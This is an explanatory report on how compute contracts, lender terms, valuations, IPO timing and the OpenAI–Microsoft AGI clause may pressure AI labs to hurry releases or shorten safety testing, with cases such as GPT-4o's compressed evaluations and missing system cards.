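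### What lenders can demand

A loan agreement usually lists events of default, such as missing a payment or breaking a covenant. A covenant is a promise the borrower makes for the life of the loan, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash. After a default, lenders can typically refuse to lend more, charge a higher rate, seize whatever the borrower pledged as security, and "accelerate" the debt, which means demanding all of it at once. Many agreements also treat a default on one loan as a default on others, so a single missed payment can make several debts due together. Lenders often waive a breach in return for a fee or tighter terms, because they may recover less if the borrower goes bankrupt.

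Anthropic's published contracts include a milder penalty for disappointing revenue. Broadcom, which supplies chips that Anthropic leases, agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes in place of cash rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, but that notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. If Anthropic misses the agreement's revenue conditions, the higher rate applies and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relayed reporting by Fortune.

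If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with a note and left it outstanding for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% interest, or about $1.90 billion at 13%. A holder who converted $1 billion of debt at the 85% price would receive shares worth about $1.18 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. The terms are unpleasant, but Anthropic would still have the chips and would have kept $1 billion of cash in a bad year.

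Google's remaining financing depends on revenue too. Anthropic can request up to $20 billion through December 2030 if it meets conditions in certain computing agreements and revenue targets for the preceding twelve months. Google can defer the part that depends on revenue. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past, but it redacted the figures in the public copy, so outsiders can't tell how far sales could fall before it missed one. Because the targets cover twelve months, a short delay would have less effect. Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on computing capacity, according to Zinner, so the "commercial milestones" reported in April were less like a sales target than the phrase suggests.

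Amazon also has a way to collect without going to court. It holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, and when they mature it can deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the big cloud companies, which it also owes. But these suppliers own shares in Anthropic, so if it got into trouble, they might rather renegotiate a minimum payment than damage their own investment.

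The lenders behind Anthropic's chip leases deal with it less directly. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company in a $63 billion deal. The company will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would owe $2.25 billion. Because this guarantee protects the lenders, Broadcom has more reason than they do to worry about Anthropic's sales.

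None of these remedies lets a lender order a release. But a lab whose revenue falls short will find that funding costs more or arrives more slowly, and its managers may decide to release a model to avoid that.

### What a delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's filed figures allow a rough estimate of how much pressure these bills create. The calculation uses a hypothetical delay.

Anthropic calculates its annual run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees. The run rate rose by $10 billion in October. If Anthropic withheld a model and growth of that size stopped for three months, the run rate would be $10 billion lower than otherwise after one month and $30 billion lower after three. The gap would average $15 billion a year, so Anthropic would lose $3.75 billion in revenue over the three months.

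The missing $3.75 billion is about 3% of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held on 30 June. Sales would continue at $81 billion a year, or about $20 billion over the three months. If the year's $70 billion of computing payments were spread evenly, $17.5 billion would come due in the same period. Anthropic could therefore still pay for its computing out of sales, but it would need savings or new money for some of its other costs. Its junior debt was trading at about 8.5% in October, according to thezvi. Borrowing the missing amount at that rate would cost about $320 million a year.

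The estimate leaves out what happens after the three months. If customers who were waiting for the new model adopt it at once, sales return to their old path and the loss ends. If growth only resumes at its earlier pace, revenue stays $30 billion a year lower than it would have been. Anthropic would then lose another $22.5 billion over the next nine months, for a total of about $26 billion in the first year. This total is closer to what it would lose under a permanently slower schedule, with every later model also arriving three months late.

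A halt to all sales would be much worse. Anthropic would lose about $20 billion of revenue in a quarter while at least $17.5 billion in payments fell due. The two sums shouldn't be added together, because only the second is money going out. Anthropic would have to pay the $17.5 billion from savings, along with wages and all other expenses.

| Three-month event | Amount | Share of Anthropic's $131.7 billion | Share for a lab with $20 billion |
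|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops, then catches up | $3.75 billion of lost revenue | 3% | 19% |
| Growth stops and never catches up | $26.25 billion of lost revenue over a year | 20% | 131% |
| All sales stop | $17.5 billion of computing bills | 13% | 88% |

Anthropic could survive even the last of these for a quarter, so its contracts don't force it to release any particular model on time. But they do make a long stop impossible. With no sales, the savings it held in June would cover its computing bills for about a year and a half, not counting the proceeds of its November share sale. Computing payments will average more than $100 billion a year after the first twelve months, and its run rate in October was $81 billion. Anthropic has to grow just to meet those payments, and it expects to grow by releasing models, so the contracts put much more pressure on its pace of releases over several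 years than on any one launch date.

The fixed bills also matter less to a single release decision than their size suggests. Anthropic would owe Google $121.3 billion whether it released a model in March or in June. The delay would cost it nearly the same $3.75 billion in revenue even if it owed Google nothing. A lab that paid only for the computing it used would save a little by serving fewer customers, but only a little, because serving costs are about 15 cents of each dollar Anthropic earns. The bills change the decision mainly when a delay might leave the lab unable to pay them or push its revenue below a target its lenders have set.

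### OpenAI, and labs with less cash

The lab with $20 billion in the table is hypothetical. It has Anthropic's sales and bills but much smaller savings. Without sales, it could pay its computing bills for less than four months. If a delay took away a year's growth, the lab would use up its savings unless it raised more money, and it would have to seek that money just as its growth stalled. Its managers would have good reason to see a longer safety test as a threat to the company. A lab that already spent more than it earned would reach that point sooner.

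OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so it is hard to tell how close the company is to this position. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI had announced a five-year, $300 billion agreement with Oracle, on top of its plans with AMD and Nvidia. The Oracle figure is a year old. OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project, with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX.

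The Oracle agreement alone would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year if payments were spread evenly, while its revenue run rate passed $40 billion in July 2026. The payments probably start lower and rise as Oracle delivers capacity, and OpenAI's sales are growing too. OpenAI also raised $122 billion in early 2026, though how much of that remains isn't public. If its contracts have minimums like Anthropic's, a long delay would be more dangerous for OpenAI because its losses are deeper. But it may be able to delay longer than the headline sums suggest if it can cancel or postpone much of the capacity.

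## Valuation pressure and shortened safety testing

Delaying a model's release can hurt a lab's shareholders even if the lab has plenty of cash and no payment condition to meet. Its founders, staff and backers own shares whose price depends on what investors expect the next models to earn.

### How a share price can affect a release

Investors value a frontier lab mostly on growth it hasn't yet achieved. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its October run rate of $81 billion. At such a high valuation, a small change in expectations can matter more than the money a delay costs.

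The damage from the hypothetical three-month delay, which leaves Anthropic's run rate at $81 billion instead of $111 billion, depends mostly on how investors interpret it. If they think the lost growth is gone for good and value the company in proportion to its run rate, they will mark it down by 27%, or roughly $405 billion, compared with about $26 billion of revenue lost in the first year. If they think sales will catch up, they have little reason to subtract more than the $3.75 billion lost during the delay, which is 0.25% of the company's value.

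A private lab's valuation matters most when it next raises money. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). If both valuations exclude the new money, investors putting in $20 billion would get about 1.6% of the company at the lower valuation, instead of 1.4% at the higher one. That difference would barely affect OpenAI's budget, but an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the higher valuation would have about $893,000 at the lower one. A lab's valuation may therefore matter more to its employees than to its budget.

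A new model helps a lab argue for a higher valuation. During the same fundraising campaign, OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship, according to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers. OpenAI put its run rate at $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of 2026. This shows that OpenAI used the release to attract investors, but not that it timed the release for them.

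Staff usually turn their shares into cash through a tender offer, in which outside investors buy existing shares at an agreed price. The lab receives none of the money, but its employees may make more from one sale than from years of salary. Anyone who argues for another month of tests on a model may then be acting against their own and their colleagues' financial interests.

A lab planning a stock-market listing also has to worry about timing. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They settled on $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, The Paypers reported. When valuations change that quickly, a lab has reason to list while investors are willing and to have good news ready when it does.

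### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board came into conflict with shareholders' interests on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. At the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were close to completing a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). That was about three times its April valuation, HRKatha reported.

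The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock. OpenAI had about 770 employees, who would have received an average of up to $1.3 million each if they had been the only sellers. The true average was probably lower, since former employees and other shareholders could sell too.

By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Microsoft and Thrive pressed for Altman's return, according to press accounts at the time, and investors listed possible new directors. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. OpenAI reinstated Altman late on Tuesday. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track. Employees got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell.

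The sale gave staff a large financial reason to want Altman back, but no public evidence shows how much it influenced them. Many were also loyal to him, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the board had explained very little. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had serious complaints about Altman, yet she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted him to stay. She testified in 2026 that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). A director who feared the same thing could have agreed to bring Altman back without considering anyone's shares.

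The case is also limited evidence about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for a committee of OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI hasn't published the full review. Many press accounts, including HRKatha's, attributed the dismissal to a dispute over how fast OpenAI was developing and selling AI.

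Some of that mistrust did involve releases. Murati testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). She said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without any communication with the directors. WilmerHale's finding can still be right, because a director can object to being misled about a launch without believing the launch was dangerous.

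Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman later called the outcome a governance failure, saying in a podcast interview quoted by California Insider that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". A board in that position might struggle to stop a release that staff and investors badly wanted. But shareholders would have less reason to fight a month's delay to a model, which would cost them far less than losing the chief executive and most of the workforce.

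### Anthropic's shares after the listing

Before Anthropic listed, its valuation changed only when it raised money. Investors valued it at $900 billion in its May 2026 funding round, according to TheWrap. Since the listing on 19 November, investors have been able to reprice it every trading day.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). WGCU's count of new shares is slightly lower. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the strategic investors' $26 billion brought the total to more than $107 billion. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They would lose about $40 billion on paper if the hypothetical delay reduced the company's value by 27%.

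The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That is a 65% rise in eight days. Managers would struggle to tell how much of such a swing, if any, came from their own decisions about a model.

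On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Investors had other reasons to pay more for the shares, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay. Amodei had set out a plan for regulating AI, and traders were expecting a cybersecurity announcement. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* listed two more pieces of good news: an analyst's higher revenue estimate and the index provider MSCI's decision to include the shares, which obliges some funds to buy them. It listed the delay as bad news, and the shares might have risen more without it.

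The jump makes it hard to argue that investors automatically punish a lab for waiting. MarketWatch reported that Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected no material effect on revenue unless Anthropic extended the delay, and wrote that investors already allowed for short delays. He was treating it as a delay after which sales catch up. It would be a harder test of investors' tolerance if a lab spent six months holding back a model that customers already expected while a rival released a better one.

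### Evidence from other industries

Listed companies also publish quarterly results, which analysts forecast. Missing a forecast can hurt the share price, so managers sometimes change how they run the business to meet one. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. They asked what a company might do, within accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter.

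About 80% said their company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55% said it might delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value, and 39% said it might offer customers incentives to buy sooner. Asked separately, 78% said they would give up some value to report smoother earnings.

Safety testing is like maintenance in that it uses resources now and mainly prevents trouble later, but cutting it would save a lab very little money. OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the human evaluators for one model's tests in 2024, which is trivial next to a frontier lab's revenue. Testing mostly takes time, so the 39% who would hurry customers into buying are a better comparison than the 80% who would cut spending. A lab could similarly bring sales forward by releasing a model in the last month of a quarter instead of the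 first month of the next.

The survey has other limits as a guide to AI labs. The executives described what they might do, and most worked at established companies that investors judged on profit. Investors currently judge Anthropic more on its growth. Finance chiefs also don't usually decide when an AI model is safe to release, though they may tell the decision-maker how much a delay will cost.

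In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared US government records of workplace injuries and illnesses with companies' earnings relative to analysts' forecasts. A company that only just meets a forecast is more likely to have strained to do so than one that misses or easily beats it. If straining makes work more dangerous, injuries should be most common among companies that only just meet forecasts.

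In the study, injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or narrowly beat earnings forecasts than at other companies. At a workplace that would otherwise have 40 injuries a year, that means two to six more. The same companies also gave employees heavier workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which makes it more plausible that earnings pressure caused the additional injuries. But companies weren't assigned forecasts at random, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the gap.

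This study supports the general claim that financial targets can make a company less safe without anyone deciding to harm people. Its numbers don't transfer to AI, because factories and warehouses have enough injuries to measure, while an AI lab's safety framework is meant to prevent disasters that may never have happened before. A lab could therefore skimp on tests for years without any visible effect.

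The differences between companies may be more useful for understanding AI labs. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between forecasts and injuries where unions were stronger, where insurance premiums rose more sharply after injuries, and where companies did more business with the government. Pressure did less harm where someone could penalize the company for being careless. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might hurt have no contract with the lab and no way to raise its costs before the harm happens.

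### Which releases were rushed or poorly documented

If valuation pressure were shortening safety work at AI labs, we should see signs of this in the releases that critics have called rushed. The table shows the time between each release and its system card, along with the lab's fundraising around that time.

| Model | Released | System card | Gap | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | $6.6 billion round five months later |
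| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | None needed for the model |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | $40 billion round agreed two weeks earlier |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | $10 billion raised about a week earlier |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day | None | Amazon's $50 billion deal three weeks later |

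GPT-4o is the most thoroughly documented case of shortened testing. It was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its *Preparedness Framework*, and the company squeezed the tests into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three people told the Washington Post, in an investigation the Sun Journal republished, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

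OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said the team had held practice runs for weeks and lined up evaluators in several cities. He said its leaders had agreed in April that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if testing of the new one revealed anything alarming. He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but said the team had decided afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

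The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour because it let the company keep its launch date without releasing the new version. It didn't give anyone more time to notice a problem, though. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group beforehand that it would have little time to analyse the results. OpenAI says more than 70 outside experts also helped assess GPT-4o's risks, but extra testers don't fully make up for a rushed review of their findings.

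None of the people quoted blamed investors. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team and resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leaders can favour products to please customers, investors or themselves. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, which suggests that rivalry influenced the date. The timing is the only evidence for this, but OpenAI had no large funding round under way that would explain the date equally well.

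The following spring, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had been given six months with GPT-4, and that one current tester called the new schedule "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the same Financial Times article on 11 April, so all three accounts rest on one investigation.

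OpenAI said that it had automated some of its tests and that it tested models in nearly final form. This defence is partly reasonable, because GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, whereas by 2025 OpenAI was releasing several related models a year and could reuse its tests. But automation doesn't replace the slow work of finding out what a skilled person can get a model to do. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 before its release on 16 April, also noted that it had relatively little time to do so.

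The press accounts attribute the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI had agreed to a $40 billion investment two weeks before the article appeared, but the condition attached to part of that money concerned its corporate structure. The investors had already set the price, so a quick release in April couldn't improve it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

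Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most useful comparison, because Google had no need to raise outside money for it. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Critics called the first version of the card sparse. Google replied that the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Large numbers of people used the model despite the experimental label. A month before the release, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had written to staff that competition had accelerated and that the final race to AGI was under way. His memo is direct evidence that Google's leaders were thinking about competition, although it didn't mention the model card.

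xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had no results with which to check this until August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the launch, and although both worked for competitors, they were right that the card was missing. xAI had just raised $10 billion in debt and shares, so it wasn't hurrying to close that deal. It may have wanted a strong model before seeking more, but there is no public evidence of that. Poor habits are at least as good an explanation, since publishing a card would not have required xAI to delay Grok 4 if the tests were already done.

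The closest case from 2026 is a dispute over safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and its system card on the same day, and treated the model as having reached the "High" threshold for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had left them out. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day, while OpenAI was negotiating with Amazon and other investors, so either rivalry or investor pressure could explain the timing.

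These cases point to rivalry more than investor pressure as the immediate cause. Participants and company leaders named competitors or products, and nobody reported an investor asking for a shorter test. Google was late even though it didn't need investors' money. Valuation may still help explain why competition mattered so much. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic before the listing, said he expected most of the value to go to whoever is at the frontier.

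### Whether business customers reward safety

Labs respond that businesses don't want to buy dangerous products, so a careful lab will sell more and its investors should welcome the care. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made this case to Wired in December 2025. If she is right, a high valuation gives a lab more reason to test its models, because it has more to lose from an accident.

Anthropic's own success fits the argument. By September 2026 it had 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. But Claude is also very good at writing code, and many customers may have bought it for that. MarketWatch reported that Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, recommended the shares and cited Anthropic's popularity with businesses and the rapid adoption of new models that often top AI leaderboards.

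Customers' other choices suggest that they weigh safety against capability and price. In figures Reuters cited in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending that the expense platform Ramp tracked, and Anthropic's Claude Fable accounted for about 8%. In a Capgemini study, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because AI was costing more than they had budgeted. A user who runs such a model can remove many of its safeguards. A lab can't assume that a safer model will keep customers who find another one better or cheaper, although these figures don't show that businesses ignore safety.

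The argument also depends on what "safety" means. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, invent figures or follow instructions hidden in a customer's email, but it gains almost nothing from a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Safety frameworks mostly address dangers like biological weapons, which a lab could neglect while still satisfying every business customer.

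A catastrophe would eventually hurt sales too, so customers give labs some reason to prevent one. But they can't easily reward longer testing, because a model tested for one week looks the same to them as a model tested for ten. System cards could help customers tell the difference if customers refused to use a model until its card was out. The US Defense Department, which has more bargaining power than most customers, didn't insist on that with xAI. It awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million on 14 July 2025, five days after the launch of Grok 4 and five weeks before the model's card appeared.

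## AGI clauses and the promises labs make about capabilities

Investors pay for what they expect a lab's next models to do, so a lab's description of its models can be worth money. For almost seven years, Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI contained an AGI clause, a term whose effect depends on whether a lab has reached artificial general intelligence as the contract defines it. If OpenAI had reached AGI under that definition, Microsoft would have lost rights it had paid billions of dollars for.

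### The Microsoft clause, version by version

| Terms from | What AGI would have ended | Who could declare it | Definition of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's rights to any later technology | OpenAI's board | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work |
| 2023 | The same | OpenAI's board | Reportedly also an ability to earn early investors about $100 billion |
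| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Not public |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | – | – |

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements, starting with its 2019 plan to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026). OpenAI took that wording almost unchanged from its charter. The definition describes a goal well enough but is a poor test for a contract, because it leaves open whether physical jobs count and how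 to measure "most".

OpenAI's board could decide that its AI had reached AGI and cut off Microsoft's access. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft went on to invest $13 billion and build products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models, so it soon had much more to lose.

The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Information based this on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition. The 2019 definition is publicly available in the contract, but the 2023 one is known only from press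 accounts.

As reported, the test required only an ability to generate the profits. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, but it could in principle have declared AGI before then based on a forecast, which Microsoft could have disputed.

The amount may also have been rising. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's account of the trial. A footnote showed a 20% annual increase from 2025. If the maximum payout grew at that rate, Microsoft's share would have reached about $191 billion after four increases, and the profit test would have become harder for OpenAI to meet each year.

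When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft limited the consequences of declaring AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access was due to end after 2030 anyway. Nolan (2025) concluded that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership.

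The announcement left out who would choose the experts and what definition they would apply. The reported profit test no longer made much sense, because the restructuring had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, leaving no maximum payout to measure against. In a joint statement in February (OpenAI, 2026), the companies wrote that the contractual definition "remains the same", but they did not disclose it.

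Two months later they appear to have dropped the clause. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. He is probably right about the licence and the payments, but the announcement doesn't mention research methods, so an AGI finding could conceivably still affect Microsoft's access to those.

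OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would violate their contract, according to reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. This led the companies to change the contract, without anyone needing to claim a breakthrough.

### Who gained from an early declaration

Until October 2025, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it would have regained sole control of its most valuable technology. Microsoft stood to gain from a later declaration. Even without declaring AGI, OpenAI could use the clause to bargain for Microsoft's support for its restructuring. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing and money, and a disputed declaration could have led to years in court.

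The clause was also meant to keep the most capable systems under a nonprofit's control and away from an outside investor. When OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights past AGI, it lost some of that protection, but it also had much less incentive to exaggerate its systems' capabilities.

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would save roughly $10 billion in payments to Microsoft if the panel verified AGI a year earlier. This estimate assumes that OpenAI earned $50 billion a year, the run rate it later gave investors, and paid Microsoft 20% of it. The 20% is borrowed from the rate that Microsoft paid OpenAI on its own sales of OpenAI's models. Microsoft would lose the $10 billion, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it might recover $2.7 billion through a rise in the value of its shares, for a net loss of $7.3 billion. OpenAI would gain less than $10 billion if the payments from Microsoft stopped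 too.

An early declaration of AGI would have freed Microsoft from one restriction, the limits on how much computing power it could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology. This would have been a small consolation, because those limits were well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

The April 2026 amendment made the timing of AGI nearly irrelevant to these payments. GeekWire relayed a report that their total is capped at $38 billion. At $10 billion a year, OpenAI would reach the cap in just under four years, whether or not anyone concluded that its models were AGI.

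### The "Five Levels" paper

While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a commercial reason to be careful about how it described progress towards AGI. In July 2024, managers showed staff a five-level scale. The levels were chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a person, "agents" that take actions, "innovators" that make inventions, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The managers said OpenAI was about to reach the second level. The Decoder matched the charter's definition of AGI to the fifth.

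That match was open to dispute. Fortune (2024) criticised the scale for having no clear place for superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all humans together) and noted that researchers didn't agree on OpenAI's definition of AGI. Google DeepMind had published a quite different scale the year before.

WIRED reported in June 2025 that the AGI clause had complicated the publication of an OpenAI paper on the "Five Levels". If OpenAI had published a scale with AGI at the top, Microsoft could have quoted it against any declaration of AGI made at the third or fourth level. A scale that treated AGI as a matter of degree would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had crossed a threshold.

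This gives OpenAI a motive for holding the paper back, but doesn't establish that it did so for that reason. Labs also hold back papers that are unfinished or that their own researchers dispute. If the clause did delay this one, an investor's contract affected what the public could learn about how a lab measures its progress, even though the contract had no terms about publishing research.

### What is known of Amazon's definition

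Amazon's 2026 contract with OpenAI may have contained an AGI clause that would release money to the lab instead of ending an investor's rights. Amazon blacked out the definition of the milestone that would have obliged it to pay. The Information reported that the milestone might be AGI, but it gave only a rough meaning of the term and didn't quote the contract. The joint statement with Microsoft doesn't define the milestone either, because the unchanged definition it refers to is the one in Microsoft's agreement.

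Amazon's deadline of five business days for payment is weak evidence that the test for AGI was one whose result neither side could easily dispute, such as a revenue figure or a panel's verdict. Companies that may have to move $35 billion in a week would want such a test, and the 2019 definition of AGI would have been a bad choice. But the five days might have started only after a formal finding, which could have taken months.

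If the milestone in Amazon's contract was AGI, then between 27 February and 27 April 2026 OpenAI had two financial reasons to want an early finding that it had reached AGI. The finding could have ended its payments to Microsoft and brought in Amazon's money. The two contracts may have defined AGI differently, so one finding might not have satisfied both.

Amazon has paid in full, so the hidden definition no longer affects any payment. It still matters for the historical record, because outsiders can't check whether OpenAI told Amazon something about its models that it didn't say publicly.

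### Promises without a clause

Labs also make narrative commitments, which are statements about future capabilities or growth that people later expect them to fulfill. OpenAI has said it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. No publicly known contract pays the company for meeting that date, but the date can still become a deadline.

Investors who believe a lab's target date will build it into their forecasts and pay more for shares. The lab then has to order enough computing power in time. A lab aiming for March 2028 that bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic does, would place its orders between September 2026 and March 2027. If there is a delay after that, the lab has to pay for the chips before it receives the revenue meant to cover them.

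Suppose the lab plans six months of training from the start of June 2027, then three months of safety tests. If training takes two months longer than planned, managers can finish the tests two months late or cut them to one month.

OpenAI could meet its target without a public release, because it can use an automated researcher internally. The pressure may then fall on when to let the system start work inside the company, a decision outsiders never see. OpenAI also decides what counts as an automated researcher, so it could meet the date with a weaker system by defining the term generously.

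Anthropic's prospectus makes a larger promise but gives no comparable date. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, it describes "Powerful AI", which "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". Such systems would control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human involvement.

thezvi read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. On his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This is one reader's interpretation of a document of some 300 pages, but Anthropic's other statements make it plausible. In June 2026 the company published an account of its progress towards recursive self-improvement, reporting that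 its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, while preparing to list its shares, was also urging an industry-wide pause.

That account could be a warning to a safety researcher and a reason to buy for an investor. If thezvi is right about the prospectus, these readings conflict, because shareholders have invested in a plan to reach a capability that Anthropic itself presents as dangerous, and they might reasonably object if the company stopped short of it.

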